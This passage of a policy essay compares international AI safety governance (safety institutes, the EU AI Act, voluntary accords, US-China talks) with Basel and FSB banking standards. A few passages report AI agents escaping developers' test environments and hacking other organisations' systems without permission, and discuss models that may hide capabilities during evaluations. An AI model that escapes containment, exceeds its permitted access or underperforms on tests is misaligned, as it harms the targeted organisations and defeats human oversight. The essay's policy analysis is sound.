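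This is harsher than grey-listing, because the FATF mostly leaves the reaction to banks, whereas Trager and his co-authors wanted governments to ban imports. Aviation is a closer parallel. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines, but national authorities decide which airlines to admit. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight inadequate, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. AI certification would likewise depend on the countries with the largest markets and the best chips, whatever the other members thought.

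In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body modelled on a US financial self-regulator. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. Such a body can bind companies directly, which neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can do. But it has no foreign members and gives foreign governments no formal role, so it resembles those two bodies less than one might expect from its financial origin.

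### Who would belong to the club?

A later proposal started from the AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three groups of countries in which the institutes could help write standards. The first group is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

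| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for working out how a model reaches its answers |

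These ratings are judgements, but they reflect a familiar trade-off between expertise and representation. The Seoul group looks much like the Basel Committee before 2009, when a few mostly rich countries had the expertise and only they could vote.

Fort assigns the thresholds to this group because they reflect how much risk its members will accept, and like-minded countries can agree on that more quickly. But outsiders bear some of the risk. If the group sets a threshold too high and a company releases a model that is good at hacking, criminals can use it against a bank in Nairobi as easily as one in London. This is an argument for giving outsiders a say on thresholds above all other standards. A counterargument is that a slow global committee might produce no threshold at all, which would leave the bank in Nairobi no safer.

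The globally inclusive group already exists as a joint AI committee of two private standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Brazil, Egypt and India take part alongside Canada and Germany, and each national delegation has an equal vote, which no non-member has on the Basel Committee.

But the committee normally revises its standards only every five years, although it can act sooner, and readers have to pay for most of them. In 2023, Ho and colleagues already described the previous year's frontier models as outdated. The committee has also focused more on terminology and general risk management than on the dangers of the most capable models. Fort thought all three groups could work in parallel and did not want governments to choose just one. The institutes would take part in each group to keep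 the standards consistent.

### The bodies that governments have set up

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science most closely resembles Fort's first group. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it in December 2025. By then the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

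The network's work is mostly technical. In 2025 several members jointly tested how AI agents behave in different languages, including whether they leak sensitive information. This testing is closer to a Basel working group or impact study than to a Basel standard. It is still useful preparation for a standard, because a safety threshold is of little use if two institutes measure the same model and get different results.

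Kenya, which has no seat in the FSB's Plenary or on the Basel Committee, was a founding member of this network, but China was not. The Basel Committee could set a credible standard for international banks because its members supervised nearly all the important ones, and from 2009 those members included China. Without China, the network lacks one of the two countries that develop most frontier AI.

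In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) published a voluntary code of conduct under its Hiroshima AI Process, though it is addressed to organisations that develop advanced AI, such as companies, rather than governments. Its 11 actions include testing models before release and reporting what they can and cannot do. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Anyone can read the answers, but nobody independently verifies them.

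The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested parties. The panel reviews evidence and must not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. It had scheduled the first full meeting of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

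| Body | Members | Output | Channel for outsiders | Compliance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, for comparison | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Detailed standards for banks | Public comment, Basel Consultative Group, observers | Peer reviews of members' rules |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and advice on methods | No equivalent of the FSB's regional groups | None |
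| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 governments, with the OECD as host | Companies' public reports on a voluntary code | A "Friends Group" of about 50 countries and regions | No independent verification |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, no more than two of the same nationality | Annual summary of evidence | Nominations and briefings | Not applicable |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | Companies, researchers and civil society can attend | None |

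The Hiroshima code would be awkward for a non-member government to adopt because it is addressed to AI developers. Basel standards set out what regulators should require of banks, so Bangladesh can turn them into domestic rules. Bangladesh could quickly sign up to the code's aims, but to enforce them it would still have to decide which developers to cover, who should supervise them and what to do if they refused to comply.

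### Bailey's letters to the G20

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, also discussed frontier AI in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in North Carolina (Bailey 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). The FSB published the letter on 31 August 2026, after several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked other organisations. Bailey's most immediate concern was that frontier AI would make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more numerous.

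He also wrote that many jurisdictions lack protocols "to manage the development, release, and deployment" of frontier models, a subject mostly outside finance (quoted in *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times). He thought differences between countries' laws and cyber defences could become a weakness, because banks in many countries share the same technology suppliers. He therefore said supporting safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority, according to *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia.

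Bailey addressed his request to governments because the financial authorities in the FSB can do little about it themselves. They can tell a bank to repair its software faster or to practise restoring its systems after an attack. The European Central Bank, for example, had asked euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the new threats. But financial regulators generally have no power to stop an AI company from releasing a model. In its announcement of the letter, the FSB said it was considering what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

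Those steps concern the users of AI. According to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026), the FSB is examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models in their cyber defence and recover better from severe disruption. Access may be a problem, since Channel NewsAsia reports that the US government tightly controlled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and at one point restricted it to US nationals. Such a restriction may keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also stops foreign banks from using it to find their own weaknesses first. Most FSB members, like non-members, have no say in US restrictions.

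Bailey wrote again on 12 October, three days before the G20 ministers and governors met in Bangkok. He again listed AI among the main risks, along with volatile government bond markets and private credit, and submitted the FSB's final practices for firms that adopt AI. According to the FSB's announcement, reproduced in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), safe adoption across the financial system will remain important on next year's agenda. The announcement does not repeat the August call for governments to support safe model release. The omission doesn't mean that Bailey had changed his mind, since the FSB can work on adoption by banks without anyone else's permission.

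His letters make the FSB a fairly influential advocate of AI safety standards, because its audience includes the finance ministers of both the United States and China. But they do not make it a candidate to write those standards, which would require a wider mandate from the G20, people who can evaluate models, and members with legal authority over the companies that build them.

### What binds frontier developers now

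The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching binding law on frontier developers in Europe or the United States. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, must also test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

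In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Those rules are separate from the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so bad publicity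 might deter a company as large as the one in the European example more than the fine would. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Other countries have binding rules too. China requires security assessments for many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These laws overlap, but no international body wrote a common text for them. A global developer has to work out for itself where one set of documents will satisfy several regulators.

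On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. On paper it still asks for an outside auditor, whereas California's law lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors and only requires them to disclose what they do.

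The accord has some features of the soft law that the FSB and the Basel Committee produce. But a Basel standard is an agreement among regulators, who can then force banks to comply. The accord is an agreement between one government and six companies, and no regulator has promised to turn it into a rule. A foreign government could copy its three elements into law, but it had no part in choosing them and would have no forum for requesting changes.

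### The United States and China

The largest gap in any AI club would be the lack of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The two governments held an official meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to regular meetings under the Biden administration. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

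The incident channel fits Fort's second group rather well. She suggested incident response standards for the United States and China because such standards could build trust and set a basic level of safety without requiring the two countries to share values. An agreement to tell each other about accidents is still much less than a common rule on how to prevent them. The two governments have announced no safety standard, no procedure for checking each other's developers and no way for other countries to join or comment.

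The two countries already have such a forum for finance, the Basel Committee, where their officials negotiate rules for each other's largest banks. The AI dialogue is so far only between the two governments, and Kenya, Brazil or even France can only find out afterwards what the two discussed.

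## Could frontier AI safety standards spread among non-members in the same way?

Frontier AI safety standards could spread beyond the countries that write them, but probably most easily to the countries where they matter least. Every country has banks, so a government that adopts and enforces a Basel standard makes its own banks safer. Very few countries have a company that develops frontier AI, and the rest can only set conditions on foreign models. Most of their reasons for adopting bank rules are also weaker for AI or do not exist yet.

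### What a country without developers would adopt

Suppose a club of states with frontier developers agrees on one standard. The standard requires independent experts to test how well a model can break into computer systems before its developer releases it, and it bars the release if the results are too alarming. The club would probably include the United Kingdom but not Ghana.

The British government could apply the standard directly, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government's AI Security Institute already tests models. But Parliament would have to legislate first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. Four of them concern things the cyber standard would need: a statutory power to demand access to a model (the government has none), safety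 evidence before release, independent checks of developers' claims, and the power to stop a developer.

Ghana has no developer to inspect, so its government would have to act where foreign models enter the country. Some of these are open-weight models, meaning the developer has published the trained model so anyone can download and run it.

| Where Ghana could act | What it could require | Main weakness |
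|---|---|---|
| Sale | Suppliers offer only tested models to Ghanaian customers | Developers sell over the internet and may have no office in Ghana |
| Public procurement | Ministries and state companies buy only tested models | Private buyers can ignore the rule |
| Data centres | Operators find out which customers train or run large models | Most of the models Ghanaians use run abroad |
| Open-weight models | Public bodies use only tested ones | Anyone can still download the others |

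Procurement is the easiest of these, since a government can often change what it buys without a new law. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point to the precedent of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A US executive order and later purchasing rules made the list a normal requirement for suppliers, without a treaty. Once a supplier has written the list for the US government, it can send the same list to Ghana's government at almost no cost. Wasi and colleagues want information about the risks of AI systems to spread in the same way, though a buyer as large as the US government would probably have to ask for it first.

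A small market cannot demand much alone. Suppose the cyber test costs $3 million and the developer earns $1 million a year in Ghana. If only Ghana requires the test, the developer will stop selling there. If British law already requires it, sending the results to Ghana might cost $20,000, and the developer will stay. Ghana therefore does best to copy a rule that large markets already enforce, which leaves it less room to adapt the rule than non-members have with Basel III. If it wanted to know whether a model's safeguards also work in Twi, it would have to persuade larger countries to require that test too.

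Even then, Ghana's conditions would hardly reduce the danger the test addresses, since criminals abroad could still use an untested model to attack a bank in Accra. If the British test keeps a dangerous model off the market, the bank is safer even though Ghana may have adopted no rules. Ghana's rules would help mainly with the models that Ghanaians use, such as an AI agent in a ministry that enters other systems without permission.

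### Access to markets and technology

The earlier inequality for Basel standards weighs access, reputation and avoided pressure against compliance costs and lost policy freedom. Each term looks different for AI.

A bank's access to foreign markets depends partly on its home country's rules, but an AI company mostly has to earn access by itself. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems affect people inside it. A Ghanaian start-up that sells a diagnostic tool to a French hospital must satisfy the Act whatever Ghanaian law requires, so it gains little if Ghana copies the Act. The EU could change this by giving AI companies credit for good supervision in their home countries, as it does for banks. The Act already goes a small way towards this by allowing the EU to recognise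 testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement.

Access to technology depends much more on what governments do. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed, although none has a seat in the FSB's Plenary or belongs to the Basel Committee. A country that wants advanced American chips has a reason to show Washington that it can keep them secure.

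Access to chips is the closest AI counterpart to market access for banks, and it may well be a stronger incentive, because a country without chips cannot build a large AI industry. But the signatories agreed on the security of technology and infrastructure, so a country could comply by guarding its chips without checking whether the models running on them had been tested. The United States could also make testing a condition of access, much as Trager and his co-authors proposed.

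### Investors

Rwanda's and Ghana's leaders hoped that investors would see the adoption of Basel III as a sign that their banks were sound. There is little evidence of a similar effect for AI. A company choosing where to build a data centre needs cheap power, land and a reliable supply of chips, and nobody seems to have measured whether it also prefers countries with rules on model safety.

Reputation among investors is currently a weak reason to adopt AI safety standards. Some governments fear that strict rules will instead drive investment away, and that concern helped persuade the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI. Adopting the standards might start to attract investors if insurers charged companies more for using untested models, because companies in a country that required tests would then pay less for insurance.

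### Foreign suppliers

Foreign banks were the weakest of the proposed forces behind the spread of Basel standards. Foreign AI companies could matter much more, because they supply nearly all the frontier models that people in other countries use. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the European Commission will often release the same model in Ghana, so Ghanaians benefit from the European rule without any decision by their government.

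Voluntary promises can spread in this way too. On 9 November 2026, nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting models down, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". In December, companies including Google and Nvidia agreed to ten further principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

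A country that relies on its suppliers' good practice has no recourse when that practice changes. Suppliers can also treat countries differently, sometimes on their own government's orders. For example, the US restriction on Anthropic's Mythos model shut out foreign banks regardless of how careful they were.

### Outside reviewers

No outside body regularly grades how well a country oversees frontier AI, so governments have no bad report or grey list to avoid. The IMF publishes an AI Preparedness Index for 174 economies, but it measures factors such as skills, digital infrastructure and the general quality of regulation. The UN's scientific panel has published a brief on the risk that humans lose control of AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but the panel reviews evidence and does not assess governments.

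Some governments want to create such a reviewer. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Norway's prime minister, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). Unlike the Basel Committee, the IAEA has about 180 member states, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites under legal agreements with each country.

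A former OECD official suggests a milder model in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a technical body assesses each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so a country cannot block its own bad report. Countries may also write different laws as long as the results are comparable. This would suit Ghana better than a single detailed test. But the reviewers would first have to decide what a country without developers should achieve, and there is no agreed answer.

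### Professional networks

The same IPS Journal article argues that the Basel Committee works because its officials have roughly the same mandate, and that AI has no equivalent. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. The European Commission can fine developers, but the description fits most non-members of the FSB and the Basel Committee. Ghana might send someone from its Cyber Security Authority to an international meeting while another country sends a data protection lawyer or a trade official, and they would have less to teach each other than two bank supervisors would.

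The international network of AI institutes is the best existing counterpart. The Paris Declaration recognised that the network could help make test methods accessible to countries in different regions. Kenya was a founding member, but most developing countries have no institute that could join.

Bank supervisors could spread part of a standard sooner, since they already meet through the FSB's regional groups and the Basel Consultative Group. The last two of the FSB's 12 practices on AI cover cyber risks and outside suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. A supervisor in Ghana could use them to ask banks whether their AI suppliers had tested for dangerous cyber capabilities. This would go beyond the practices' original purpose and cover only banks, but banks are among the most likely targets of an attack.

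### Cheap to adopt, with little reason to

For a country without developers, both sides of the inequality are small. It needs only a few officials because it can accept test results from elsewhere. It also gives up little freedom because it has no company to protect. A country that hopes to have its own frontier developer is in a very different position. The table uses invented values in millions of dollars a year. A is access, R is reputation, P is avoided pressure, C is compliance cost and F is lost policy freedom.

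| Country | A + R + P | C + F | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no developer and expects none | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Hopes to have a frontier developer | 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 | 8 + 40 = 48 | No |

The second country must hire people who can test models, and it may slow down a company it considers important to national security. Outside pressure would have to be worth more than 37 to change its decision. Something like the FATF's grey list might be enough, but the mild encouragement behind Basel III would not be.

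A count of adopters could therefore be misleading. If 100 countries without developers adopted the cyber standard but one country with a careless developer refused, the count would be high even though the danger remained.

### What has spread so far

Principles for AI have already spread almost everywhere, but only a few places have enforceable duties on frontier developers. The table's entries for the older texts come mainly from Golpayegani and colleagues.

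| Text | Governments behind it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | 38 OECD members and 8 others | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | 193 countries | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 18 countries and the EU have signed | Binding after ratification, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None |
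| Paris Declaration (2026) | 9 countries, with 9 companies | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 EU countries | Binding, with fines |

Golpayegani and colleagues examined 13 documents on AI from the EU and other international bodies, and only the AI Act was a regulation. A government can endorse the UNESCO recommendation without hiring an inspector or changing a law. If researchers counted endorsement as adoption, AI principles would have spread more widely than any version of the Basel rules, but with much less effect.

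The September call reverses the usual pattern of a club standard. The Basel Committee's members had the large banks, wrote the rules and waited for others to adopt them. Of the call's 20 signatories, 12 have no seat of their own in the FSB's Plenary, and very few have a frontier developer. They are asking for rules that would bind companies in other countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the call sets no technical thresholds.

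Britain and France did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Sierra Leone has no authority that evaluates frontier models, so the promise commits it to little for now. The French announcement also included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

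Laws have spread more slowly and selectively. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws after the EU did, and each places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, as the AI Act does. Vietnam and Kazakhstan are not members of the FSB or the Basel Committee. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026 and requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, a procedure also used in European product law. These similarities are strong evidence of European influence, though legislators could also have decided to grade risks independently of the EU.

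These countries have mostly adopted the AI Act's approach to regulating particular uses of AI, such as approving bank loans. South Korea also put safety duties on developers of very large models. But its threshold is ten times the EU's, its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised companies at least a year without fines. A regulator who counted components, as Jones and Zeitz did for Basel, would count South Korea as having a frontier safety rule, even though a large developer could break it at almost no cost.

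### Is a safety test harder to check than a capital ratio?

A supervisor can recalculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, but no comparable calculation shows that an AI model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes in a test's wording can strongly affect a model's results, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a model could cause harm. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

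Rare successes are one reason. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain kind of system on each attempt, and testers let it try 50 times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the testers will probably report that the model cannot break in. Criminals who run the same model 1,000 times should expect about ten successes. They may succeed more often if they find instructions that the testers did not think of.

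Such tests can also be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer basic questions about a dangerous task is probably harmless, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. A model may know a lot about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Two honest regulators could therefore see the same result and disagree about whether to allow the release, whereas two bank supervisors with the same accounts would at least agree on whether a bank's capital ratio was above 8%.

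A bank can overstate its capital ratio by reporting bad loans as healthy, and its supervisor can let it. But supervisors know how to detect this, because they can open the loan files and see who has stopped paying. AI regulators do not yet have an agreed method for finding out whether a model that does badly on a test is capable of more.

A regulator could instead check what the developer did. It can establish whether independent experts had access to the model, how many attempts they made, and whether the company can shut the model down. ISO 27001, an information security standard that companies around the world use, works roughly like this. Wasi and colleagues warn that the standard covers how a company manages security, whereas an AI standard also has to cover how a product behaves. A rule about process would be easier for Ghana to copy and verify, but a developer could follow every step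 and still release a dangerous model.

### Rules that take years, models that take months

Basel III is more than 15 years old, and many Basel Committee members still do not have all of it in force. Leading AI models can be out of date within months, so a safety standard that took as long to come into force would describe models nobody used anymore.

Even ordinary technical standards, with their five-year reviews, may be too slow. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with AI companies' own safety frameworks, which list specific dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Companies change these frameworks faster, but they often don't explain why they set a threshold where they did or how a test result relates to the likelihood of harm.

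Thresholds based on computing power have the same problem. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, international oversight would begin at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. A club would also have to keep revising its threshold as training became more efficient. Under one proposal, governments would meet every year to do this, but some researchers think a revision every couple of months may be necessary.

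International bodies can work faster when they do not write binding rules. The FSB took about four months to turn its draft practices on AI into a final text, which has stronger advice on AI agents than the draft. A club for frontier AI could likewise issue interim guidance and correct it often.

The delay would then come when non-members put the guidance into law. Chile had to wait for its Congress before adopting Basel II, and a country that needs a new act for each revision would always be behind. It could avoid this with a law requiring developers to follow the latest version of the club's standard. But it would then be accepting future rules with no vote on them, which is a much bigger commitment than adopting a finished Basel text.

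### One careless developer

One developer not bound by the rules could cause serious harm everywhere. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Some critics conclude that a standard is nearly useless unless every developer follows it.

A simple calculation suggests that this is too pessimistic. Suppose there are ten developers, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a very dangerous model in a given year if it doesn't test its models and a 1% chance if it does. Assume for simplicity that these risks are independent.

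| Developers that test | Chance of at least one dangerous release in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Nine | 18% |
| All ten | 10% |

The risk nearly doubles if the tenth developer refuses to test, but getting the other nine to test still removes most of the original risk. The remaining risk would be higher if the strict rules drove researchers and customers to the tenth developer, or if that developer was much more reckless than the others.

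Banking has a similar weakness, as the failure of Herstatt showed. However, banks can refuse to lend to a foreign bank they do not trust, and supervisors can close that bank. A hospital has no similar way to avoid being targeted by a hacker who uses somebody else's model. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall it either. British MPs treat such irreversible releases as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged only that people may remove a model's safeguards and that it is important to address this risk.

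### Rivals in the same club

The United States and China have sat together in the FSB and on the Basel Committee since the 2009 enlargement, so rivalry does not rule out common standards. Each country also has a direct interest in the other's banks being sound, because a crisis in one would hurt the other. The same argument applies to AI accidents, but not to AI capabilities in general. A government that sees frontier AI as a source of military power may want its rival to follow safety rules that it would rather not follow itself. It may also worry that shared test results will reveal what its models can do.

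Recent events show both cooperation and rivalry between the United States and China. The supply-chain declaration came days before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in Shenzhen. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. The incident channel they had discussed in September was not yet operational in mid-November, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact.

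An agreement on test methods would be especially useful to non-members. The two countries could use the same test for cyber capabilities without showing each other their models, and Ghana could then ask every supplier for its result on that test. Without such an agreement, Ghana might face one standard from the country that sells it chips and another from the country that built its telecommunications network. Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* also describes how great powers that disagree may each promote their own standard and try to recruit smaller countries to it. Non-members would gain some bargaining power from the competition, but they would lose the main advantage of an international standard, which is that everyone uses the same one.

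### Could the incidents of 2026 be a turning point?

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of their developers' test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The September call cites such events as a reason for governments to act. British MPs wrote that the incidents had damaged public trust.

Crises have often produced new international bodies quickly. The IPS Journal article cites the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the FATF. Governments set up the FSB about seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. They have responded to the AI incidents at a similar pace. The September call, the White House accord, the Paris Declaration and the talks between the US and China all came within about four months of the July attack on Hugging Face.

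Their agreements are much weaker, however. Millions of people lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis, and many banks survived only with public money, which gave governments great power over them. The AI incidents did far less damage, and the companies involved are rich and provide technology that governments want. Every major country also had bank supervisors in 2008 who could apply whatever the Basel Committee agreed. Quick agreements do not always last, either. According to the IPS Journal article, the United States withdrew from the OECD's deal on a minimum corporate tax when Trump returned to office.

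The failure of Herstatt in 1974 may be a better comparison. It was also a limited event that exposed a problem between countries. The Basel Committee, which was created in response, began with the narrow question of who supervises a bank's foreign branches and did not set a global capital standard until 1988.

Governments could begin with a similarly narrow question for AI by deciding who must tell whom, and how soon, when an agent under test in one country enters a computer in another. Rivals could agree on this without agreeing on what makes a model safe. Countries without AI developers would also have a clear reason to join, because an agent might enter their systems. The G20 could take up the question in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a main topic of the discussions, according to Libnanews. The United States and China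 belong to the G20, but Ghana would again have to rely on members such as South Africa to speak for it.
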